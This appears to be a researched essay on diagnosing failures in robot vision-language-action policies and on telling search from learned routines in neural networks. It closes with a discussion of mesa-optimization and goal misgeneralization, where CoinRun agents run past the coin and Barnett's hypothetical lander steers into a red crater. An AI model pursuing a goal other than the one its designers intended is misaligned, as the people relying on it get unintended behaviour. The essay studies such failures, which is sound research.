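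They conclude that VLAs tend to ignore instructions, but their breakdown by type of task suggests that this happens mainly when the scene reveals the task. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 99.0% of the fetching tasks, but on only 53.2% of a set in which the same objects in the same arrangement serve several different goals. The picture doesn't reveal the task in that set, so the model has to use the words, and rewording them can make it fail. When the scene does reveal the task, a model can do well in training while mostly ignoring the instruction, much as the network that sorted stars from moons could do well without using shape.

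*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) supports the narrower reading. On the tasks with shared objects, altered instructions led the robot to perform other movements from the training demonstrations, so the wording did affect its behavior. In a separate test with a displaced object, the policy chose the wrong target and then tracked it to its new position. The policy could evidently locate an object well enough to follow it, but failed to select the right one.

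### Four thousand numbers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tried to locate the fault behind the losses from new viewpoints. They divide a VLA into "spatial modeling", which is the visual encoder's work, and "physical modeling", which covers the vision-language model and the action expert. Their hypothesis is that a new viewpoint mainly disturbs the first. To test it, they froze all of π0.5 and adjusted only the features that the encoder passes on:

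F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

Here F is the table of features for an image, with one row for each patch and 2,048 columns. γ and β each contain 2,048 adjustable numbers, one per column. The symbol ⊙ means that each column gets its own multiplier, and F̂ is the corrected table passed to the rest of the policy. For example, a feature with the value 2 in a column where γ = 0.5 and β = −0.4 becomes 1.5 × 2 − 0.4 = 2.6. The same 4,096 numbers apply to every patch of every image.

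The researchers trained these numbers on one demonstration of each task from the new viewpoint, then ran 50 trials per task. They also tried larger adjustments.

| What they adjusted in π0.5 | Adjustable numbers | Success from new viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5% |
| Scale and shift of the visual features | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Weights inside the visual encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
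| Weights throughout the policy | 467 million | 90.3% |

Adjusting the encoder also raised the success rates of two other VLAs, from 50.3% to 88.0% in one and from 49.5% to 84.0% in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies mainly in how the encoder represents space, and that the rest of the policy remains capable.

### Where a repair works and where a fault arose

Given the 87.1% result, the encoder probably did pick up the bowl's position from the new viewpoint, but encoded it in a form that the rest of the policy used incorrectly. The correction is the same for every image, so it contains no information about where the bowl stands in a particular scene. The policy must already have been getting that information from the images taken from the new viewpoint.

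The wrist camera complicates this a little, because it stayed where it was and could have supplied some of the information. Fei and colleagues found that three VLAs still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time when only the wrist camera worked. The repair may work partly by getting the policy to rely more on that view.

The conclusion about where the fault lies is harder to accept, because changing one component can compensate for a fault in another. Suppose the encoder correctly encodes a bowl's distance as 20 cm, and the action expert mistakenly subtracts 3 cm. Adding 3 cm to the encoded distance would bring the gripper to the bowl, even though the encoder was right. The training in this experiment couldn't distinguish such a case from a faulty encoder, because it adjusted γ and β until the movements matched the demonstration, without checking whether the features matched the scene.

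Li and colleagues also plotted the features. Features from the new viewpoint formed a cluster far from those for familiar viewpoints, and moved next to them after the researchers adjusted the encoder. But a good encoder could also produce different features when the camera moves, because the bowl is in a different part of the image.

They also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a change in the features alters the policy's choice of movements by at most L times the size of the change. If a correction brings the features to within ε of their familiar values, the choice of movements is within Lε of normal. This explains why a repair in the visual pathway can succeed, but it can't show that the fault arose there, because one of the stated assumptions is that the whole drop in performance comes from drift in the visual features.

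### Controls that would locate the fault

In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by freezing the whole policy and using a second network to redraw each image as the training camera would have seen it. π0.5's average success rate at unfamiliar viewpoints rose from 69.9% to 94.5%, and its rate for the largest shifts rose from 45.0% to 92.5%. (The starting average differs from Li and colleagues' 48.5% because the two groups tested different viewpoints.) On the longest tasks, success rose from 49.0% to 88.6%. A simpler method, which reprojected the image using true distances from the simulator, reached 81.1% on those tasks.

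This is stronger evidence than the fitted correction, because the redrawing network learned from images alone and was not tuned to produce the right movements. The policy can clearly still produce the movements it needs. But the redrawn picture goes through the encoder, so the test doesn't show whether the encoder or a later part fails on the new view.

To separate perception errors from planning errors, researchers could bypass vision and give the policy the true positions of the objects, measured from the robot's base so that they don't depend on the camera. If the policy still failed, the fault would lie after perception. A standard VLA has no input for such coordinates, so researchers would have to train a modified version. It would be easier to train a probe to read the positions from the encoder's features in the new view. If the probe read them accurately, the encoder would not be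 at fault.

Another control would be to train an equally small correction later in the network, such as 4,096 numbers inside the action expert, on the same demonstrations. If it worked just as well, the success of the visual correction would no longer suggest that the encoder was at fault. Li and colleagues didn't test this. Their nearest comparison added learned vectors to the inputs of both the vision-language model and the action expert. Across four kinds of visual change, this version succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the unadjusted policy and 90.5% for the scale-and-shift correction. So not every small adjustment helps, but this one differed from the scale-and-shift correction in both type and location, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

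Corrections on the action side can help, at least for other failures. *FailPatch* (2026) describes a method that shifts the action-side activations toward those of successful attempts when an attempt starts to go wrong. Failing and normal moments were also easier to tell apart in these activations than in the visual features.

It would also help to try the visual correction on failures with a non-visual cause, such as a new starting position. If success rose there too, the correction would be compensating for faults outside perception. Li and colleagues tested only changes of viewpoint, lighting, texture and image noise, and the last three hardly affected π0.5.

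### What to do and where to do it

A different approach is to build a policy that locates the object separately from choosing the movement. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* with their model w²VLA (short for where-what-VLA). The model receives the object name and the skill name as separate inputs. It uses the object name to mark the object's location in the image and the skill name to select the kind of movement.

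They compared it on a real robot arm with π0.5 and a third VLA, OTTER. In one scenario, the training demonstrations showed the arm rotating a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then asked for new combinations, such as rotating the banana. They gave one point for interacting with the right object, one for the right movement and one for completing the task.

On the combinations from training, all three models scored between 93% and 96% of the possible points. On new combinations, w²VLA scored 91.7%, π0.5 38.2% and OTTER 30.6%. A policy that finds the right object and gets nothing else right would score 33.3%. π0.5 and OTTER scored close to that because they usually went to the banana and then moved it back, as in training. The test was small, with six trials per combination in each of four scenarios, but these two models clearly recognised the object and chose the wrong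 movement.

Tsagkas and colleagues also ran w²VLA on the altered LIBERO tasks. The figures for π0.5 come from another paper that they cite.

| Change | π0.5 | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 88.6% |
| Camera viewpoint | 72.0% | 9.8% |
| Starting position | 76.6% | 59.9% |
| Instruction | 86.5% | 88.6% |
| Lighting | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| Background | 95.2% | 87.5% |
| Image noise | 86.7% | 88.1% |
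| Layout | 86.0% | 67.3% |

π0.5 is far sturdier than π0 was in the tests by Fei and colleagues, so the worst of those results no longer describe the best models. w²VLA's perfect tolerance of rephrased instructions is less impressive than it looks. A separate planner turns every phrasing into the same short command before the policy receives it, so the policy never has to deal with the new wording.

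The researchers also gave w²VLA the target's location in the image from the simulator, because its own recognition failed on some LIBERO objects, such as the "cream cheese", which is a plain blue box. This makes the comparison with π0.5 unfair, but it makes w²VLA more useful as a check on Li and colleagues, because the setup is close to the control in which the policy receives the true scene.

New viewpoints cut w²VLA's success from 88.6% to 9.8% even when the target was correctly marked, so failure to find the object can't explain the loss. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute it to how the policy converts a position in the image into an arm movement, which works only for the training camera. For example, the policy might learn to move the arm 8 cm when a cup appears 40 pixels to the right of the image's centre. From twice as far away, the same cup appears about 20 pixels from the centre, so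 the arm moves only 4 cm.

It isn't obvious whether to call this an error of perception. Li and colleagues make the encoder responsible for representing spatial relationships, so they would count an error in the conversion as the encoder's fault. But in w²VLA, the part that learns to move does the conversion. Either way, the policy's two parts work together for one camera and not for another, and changing either part could fix that, so there may be no single answer to which part is at fault when the viewpoint is new.

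### Sorting the losses

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) offers definitions that help with the other changes. In a perception error, the model fails to recognise a relevant object or a change in the scene. In a planning error, it has enough information but picks an unsuitable subgoal or sequence of actions. In an execution error, it has a reasonable intention but doesn't carry it out successfully. (A "planning error" in this sense doesn't imply that the model plans by search.)

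When image noise or a lighting change makes a policy fail, the fault seems to lie in perception, because the objects and the correct movements stay the same. w²VLA lost less than 2 points under either change when it was given the target's location. OpenVLA-OFT had to find the target itself, and without its wrist camera it lost 44 points under noise and 27 under lighting changes.

Failures from new starting positions look more like a problem of movement. The objects stay put, but the arm needs a different path to reach them, and w²VLA lost almost 29 points even though it had the target's location. *FLARE* suggests another possible cause, somewhere between perception and movement. A policy may judge how far the task has progressed from a narrow cue, the pose of the robot's own arm, rather than from the objects in front of it. If the arm is near the place where it would normally put an object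 down, the policy may act as though the arm were already holding one.

Layout changes cause both perception and action errors. Fei and colleagues show one model mistaking a nearby object for the plate, and an arm hitting an added object because it didn't turn in time. The target was marked when w²VLA fell to 67.3%, so mistaking the target probably doesn't explain most of the drop. In a real scene with three to five extra objects, w²VLA always attempted the right skill but sometimes closed its gripper in mid-air. That is an execution error, but the extra objects may have caused it by disturbing the ordinary visual features that w²VLA also uses.

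Fetching the soup instead of the butter, or moving the banana back instead of rotating it, is an error in deciding what to do. *Body and Soul* (2026) estimates that decision errors play a part in 43% of the failures it analysed. The robot chose the wrong target in 24% of failures and lost track of the order of steps or its progress in 19%. Even these errors can begin before the action expert. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes models whose internal features hardly change when the input changes from models whose features change but whose action expert uses only part of the difference.

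The VLAs in these tests don't attach a probability to a movement as the pet app does to a label, so the nearest thing to a confident error is a firm movement to the wrong place. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a robot heading confidently to the wrong location probably has a fault in the action expert, while one that never commits to a movement probably has a fault in the vision-language pathway. The rule is based partly on experiments in which copying the action expert's activations from one task into another, even at half strength, pulled the arm towards the first task's movements. It may not hold for altered scenes, where the arm that stops after 4 cm because the camera has moved would look just as confident.

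A wrong choice of movement also doesn't show whether the policy compared alternatives. The arm could go to the soup because the policy has a fixed response to the scene, because it learned the wrong goal, or because it searched using a faulty evaluator like KataGo's.

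## Which error patterns would separate specialised routines from search?

Specialised routines and search could both lead a robot arm to fetch the soup instead of the butter, so we can learn little from the mistake alone about which one the arm uses. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first.

Some invented numbers show how much observations can differ in this respect. Suppose a system is equally likely to consist of specialised routines or to search with a learned evaluator. Someone looks for a confident error on unfamiliar inputs and finds one. A determined person will nearly always succeed with either kind of system, so the probability of this result might be 0.95 for routines and 0.90 for search. The probability of routines then rises from 50% to only 51%:

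0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

Next, the system gets more time to think, and its errors shrink. Let the probability of that be 0.1 for routines and 0.7 for search. The probability of search is now 87%:

(0.90 × 0.7) / (0.90 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.87.

If the errors had not shrunk, the probability of routines would have risen to 76%, so the test is informative whichever way it comes out. It would take 36 independent confident errors to shift the odds as far as the shrinking errors did. (A failure can count for more when nobody went looking for it, as on a typical chess puzzle.)

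Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two observations are independent within each kind of system, so that finding the error does not change the chance that thinking time helps. That may well be false. KataGo loses its rings because its evaluator misjudges them, and search has trouble correcting this kind of error. If a searching system that has made such an error has only a 30% chance of improving with more thinking time, the final probability of search is 74%, not 87%.

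### Five tests and their loopholes

The table shows what a simple version of each hypothesis predicts.

| Test | Specialised routines | Search |
|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | Errors stay about the same | Errors shrink where looking ahead changes the best choice |
| Longer solutions | Errors depend on how familiar the situation is | Errors, or the time needed, grow with the number of continuations to check |
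| New combinations of familiar parts | Errors jump, because no learned response fits | Few extra errors, if the evaluator still applies |
| A planted misleading cue | The system follows the cue | The system rejects the cue if it can foresee the bad result |
| A change of goal | The old behaviour continues until retraining | The behaviour changes at once, if the goal is a replaceable part |

**Thinking time.** A test of thinking time needs a control, and a study of human players provides an example. *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions that each came up thousands of times in online games. The researchers used a chess engine to measure how much each position rewards calculation. If the engine ranks move a best after a search of depth 1 and move b best after a search of depth 15, the value of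 computation is U(b) − U(a), where U is the deeper search's estimate of the chance of winning. This value was 0 in one position and about 0.15 in the other. With more time, players found better moves only in the second position. Had they improved equally in both, fewer careless slips would have been a better explanation than look-ahead. The study is limited by having only two positions. Players also choose how fast a game to play, but the pattern was much the same when the researchers used the time left on the clock instead.

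A system without search can also produce this result if its computation takes time to spread. The Sokoban network needed more thinking steps for longer corridors, which would also happen if signals only had to pass from square to square. A system that searches can produce the errors expected from specialised routines if its evaluator makes the same mistake on every continuation.

**Solution length.** *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which a person traces a path through a grid and collects every gem without visiting any point twice. Depending on the puzzle, the solver has to consider between one and eight gems at a time. More errors on puzzles that require considering more gems would fit both search with limited computation and a chain of routines. If each routine is right 95% of the time, a chain of two is right 90% of the time and a chain of eight only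 66%. A searching system can also show no effect of length, because even a long solution is easy to find when every step is forced.

A better test would therefore keep the length fixed and vary the number of plausible options at each step. Six steps with two options each give 64 sequences, while six steps with four options each give 4,096. Adding options should usually increase errors much more for search than for a chain of routines, unless good pruning removes the extra options or they also make each situation harder to recognise.

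There must also be too many situations to memorise. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* makes a related criticism of the two-step task, which psychologists widely use to separate choices based on a model of the task from choices based on past rewards. The task requires only two steps of look-ahead, and anyone could explore all its possibilities. A network could learn a good response to each one.

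**New combinations.** Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 board games from tic-tac-toe and similar games by varying rules such as the size of the board or the number of pieces in the opening move. 302 people played a selection of these games for the first time. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their moves well. It scores each move by how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's.

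A network could extend its own line and block its opponent's by looking ahead, and even one move of look-ahead counts as search, but it could also be using a learned response general enough for most of these games. Good performance on new combinations may therefore show only that a routine is broad. Bad performance doesn't rule out search, because the evaluator may be at fault, as it was when KataGo faced new variations of the ring.

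In some of the gem puzzles, the nearest gem is a misleading cue, because always moving to it leads to a dead end. A system that only follows this rule will fail, while one that looks far enough ahead will take another path. However, a richer routine could also pass, for example by recognising the shapes dead ends usually have. A system that searches can still fail if it discards the right move too early, or if it finds the move and then overrides it, as the chess network seems to have done in some of its forgotten puzzles.

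One test is to change the goal. A system that searches may be able to keep its procedure and change only how it scores the options, as a route planner does when a driver asks for the cheapest route instead of the fastest. But a network trained with many goals could imitate this by learning a separate routine for each. A searching system could also fail the test because the old goal is built into its evaluator. For example, KataGo's value network predicts who will win, so a version of Go with a different aim might need a new value network, even though the search procedure would still work.

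People are an imperfect benchmark here. Some of the games that Collins and colleagues used reverse the usual goal, so whoever completes a line loses. The one-step model fitted people's moves less well in these games than in most others.

Passing several tests is better evidence of search than passing one, since a routine that improves with time doesn't automatically adapt to a new goal. But the results aren't fully independent, because one bad evaluator could make a searching system fail all five tests.

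### Inferring planning depth from moves

An observer can see a person's moves but not their plans, which is the same problem an unfamiliar network poses. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used people's moves to infer how far ahead they planned in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board.

They began with a model that searches. It gives a board s the value

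V(s) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(s, self) − Σ_i w_i φ_i(s, opponent),

where each φ_i measures a feature, such as the number of times a player has three pieces in a row with the fourth square open, and w_i is that feature's weight. The model then builds a tree of continuations:

1. It scores every legal move and discards those that fall too far below the best one.
2. It follows the line of play that looks best for both sides and examines the possible moves at the end of that line.
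3. It updates the values along the line, on the assumption that the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the player.
4. It repeats this until it happens to stop, which it does with a fixed probability after each round.

The model also adds random noise to the values and leaves out some features so that it makes human-like mistakes. Because it discards moves before checking whether they end the game, it can discard a move that would win immediately.

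For each player, the researchers looked for the settings under which the model best accounted for that player's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the tree that the model builds with these settings. In a test on moves that they had held back from the fitting, the model predicted about 41% of them correctly. A random guess among 25 empty squares would be right 4% of the time. (How much room this leaves for improvement depends on how predictable people are at all, which *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* estimates by training neural networks on the same game.)

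Van Opheusden and colleagues compared this model with 22 alternatives, including one that scores each move once and plays the best without searching deeper. They concluded that tree search was essential for predicting people's choices. The comparison is stronger evidence against shallow search than against routines, because even the version without a deeper tree scores alternatives and picks among them.

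The stronger evidence comes from response times and eye movements, because a model that predicted moves well for the wrong reasons would be less likely to predict these too. With settings fitted only to a player's moves, and an added rule for when to stop, the model's searches predicted how long the player would take, with an average correlation of 0.35. The group also recorded the eye movements of ten people, and the squares they looked at matched those the model examined, with a correlation of 0.54.

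The group also had thirty people play with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The inferred search depth increased with the time limit, but playing strength did not. Under the model, attention explains this, because people seemed to overlook more features at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of deeper search. The game results alone would have looked like evidence for routines.

The absolute search depth is less certain than the changes in it. The model fitted people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report or earlier studies found. The estimates fell when the researchers let the model stop as soon as further search was unlikely to change its choice. Estimated depth still increased with practice under various versions of this rule.

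If people recognise a useful pattern that is missing from the model's features, their good moves may look like the result of deeper search. The researchers found no evidence of this, and their conclusions held when the model was changed, but they acknowledge that it is impossible in principle to rule out.

This kind of inference doesn't always lead to the conclusion that people search deeply. Collins and colleagues compared their one-step model with random play and with a model, based on work by van Opheusden's group, that looks about five moves ahead. The one-step model best explained first-time players' moves in 37 of 41 games. The deeper model also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so search depth wasn't the only difference between the two. Late in the games, deeper models did about as well as the one-step model. Still, people seem to search little in a game they have never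 played and more once they know it.

Researchers who study networks have an advantage over psychologists because they can rerun the same position as often as they like with different amounts of computation. They can also use probes and activation patching, where psychologists use eye movements.

### When two systems make the same mistakes

Another idea is to compare the unknown system with one whose workings we know. If a network fails on the same inputs as a search program, perhaps it searches too. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a way to measure such agreement in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans by measuring error consistency*. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.)

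Two systems that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts this. If the systems have accuracies p_1 and p_2 and make independent errors, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

of the inputs. If the share actually observed is c_obs, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80 of 100 photographs. If their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same photographs.

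When the three researchers compared 16 convolutional networks with people, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. On pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, agreement between networks and people was close to zero. Two of the networks tested on these pictures were ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the primate visual system. CORnet-S is recurrent, like the Sokoban network, and ResNet-50 is not, but κ between them was 0.71, compared with 0.33 between people and about 0.07 between either network and people.

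Two systems can agree this closely and still work differently. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output, so comparing outputs can't tell them apart. The researchers therefore treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies.

Two systems may make the same errors because they share an evaluator or had similar training data, even if only one of them searches. KataGo, for example, loses to ring attacks both with and without search, so the two versions agree on many of these positions. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because two programs with the same search procedure but different evaluators could fail on quite different positions.

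κ also doesn't depend on which wrong answer a system gives. If a chess network wrongly retreats its queen and a search program makes a reckless capture in the same position, the two errors count as agreement. Comparing the specific wrong moves, and how they change with thinking time, would better distinguish specialised routines from search.

### A lander that steers towards red

Matthew Barnett argued that a system can pursue one target through many different situations without planning. He described a "switch-case" agent, named after a common programming construct. The agent repeatedly identifies the state of the world and carries out the sequence of actions that goes with that state, without ever comparing plans.

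His example is a hypothetical spacecraft in a simple landing game. The real landing pad lies between two flags, but in training it is also always red. The agent could learn three rules:

- If the red area is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If it is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35%.

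If the pad is later blue and a nearby crater is red, the agent steers competently into the crater. Three fixed responses are enough to produce this behaviour, even though the agent appears from outside to want to reach the crater. Barnett adds that calling the agent mistaken about the pad is a figure of speech. It located the red ground correctly, and one could equally well say that it has a different goal.

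The example shows that a system can pursue the wrong target without search. Barnett also claimed that such agents need not be weak, since each state could trigger an elaborate subroutine, such as one that proves a theorem or finds the fastest route to Paris. When a reader pointed out that finding a route involves search, Barnett accepted that some subroutines might search, but said that the fault would still lie in the outer loop that picks the wrong one. That answers the objection about the fault, but Barnett can no longer claim that the whole system is free of search.

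Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that defined mesa-optimizers, replied that an agent with powerful subroutines is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the state. He added that simple examples like the lander are certainly possible, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization. He said he was quite uncertain about this.

Barnett answered that one can invent an objective for anything. Suppose someone is told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails, and does so. Describing this person as maximising the chance of being a doctor in one case and a lawyer in the other adds nothing to the instruction. He thought the difference mattered in practice, because a tool for finding the objective inside a network could fail if the network only has a complicated set of conditional rules. Hubinger thought that an objective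 in several pieces would be fairly easy to interpret, and worried more about objectives that change as a result of the system's own optimisation.

Their disagreement about the word "objective" may have no clear answer, but we can test the claim about robustness. If we put a wall between the lander and the red crater, a lander following the three rules will fly into it, while one that searches and can predict the crash should go around. One could add a rule for walls, then one for moving walls, and so on. Hubinger's argument becomes more plausible as the list grows, because a general procedure may become easier to learn than all the rules. No one has shown at what point this happens in real networks.

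Real networks may also fall between specialised routines and search. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that researchers should expect a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, not a separate search module. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who probably doesn't search through variations but relies on habits formed partly by doing so in earlier games. If this is right, the calculation with two exclusive hypotheses is too simple, and it would be better to ask how much a network compares alternatives, and on which tasks.

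### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, a simple video game, provides a real counterpart to the lander. The player starts at the left of each level and must dodge monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

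They call this goal misgeneralization, where the agent stays competent but acts as if it had learned a different goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The agent couldn't have avoided the obstacles without registering where they were, which is reason to think it didn't simply misread the whole scene.

The agent might still have misread one part of the scene, the coin. An agent that can't detect a coin in the middle of a level would behave identically to one that detects the coin but has learned to go right, because both would run past it.

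The network has two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin did not discernibly change it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the end wall with one that the agent could run through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

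This makes a wrongly learned goal the better explanation, though it doesn't rule out a failure to detect the coin. The agent missed the coin much less often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. But the varied training could have taught the agent to detect the coin, to pursue it, or both, so the improvement doesn't show which problem caused the original error.

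A probe would be more direct. If it could read the coin's position from the original agent's activations while the agent ran past, the agent had almost certainly detected the coin. The behaviour alone gives only a faint hint of this. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible. *CoinRun* (2023) cautions that a small advantage in its own standard agent may come only from avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

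Sometimes there may be no definite answer to whether an agent misread a scene or had the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases. We could say that it mistook the gem for the target, or that its goal had been yellow things. As with Barnett's lander, both descriptions fit, and training had never given the agent a reason to separate colour from shape.

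None of this shows whether the agents search. If the CoinRun agent had chosen its moves by comparing the critic's values, it should have stopped at the wall, so it evidently doesn't search with that evaluator. The actor could contain another evaluator, or just a routine for running right and jumping over things.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, similar to the calculation with invented numbers. It compares a path's probability if the system pursues some goal with its probability under policies that pursue none. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and about 7% for the path of a policy that got stuck. Barnett's lander would probably pass this test too, because it heads for red from wherever it starts. The test separates competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence,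 but both search and a good set of routines can produce competent pursuit.
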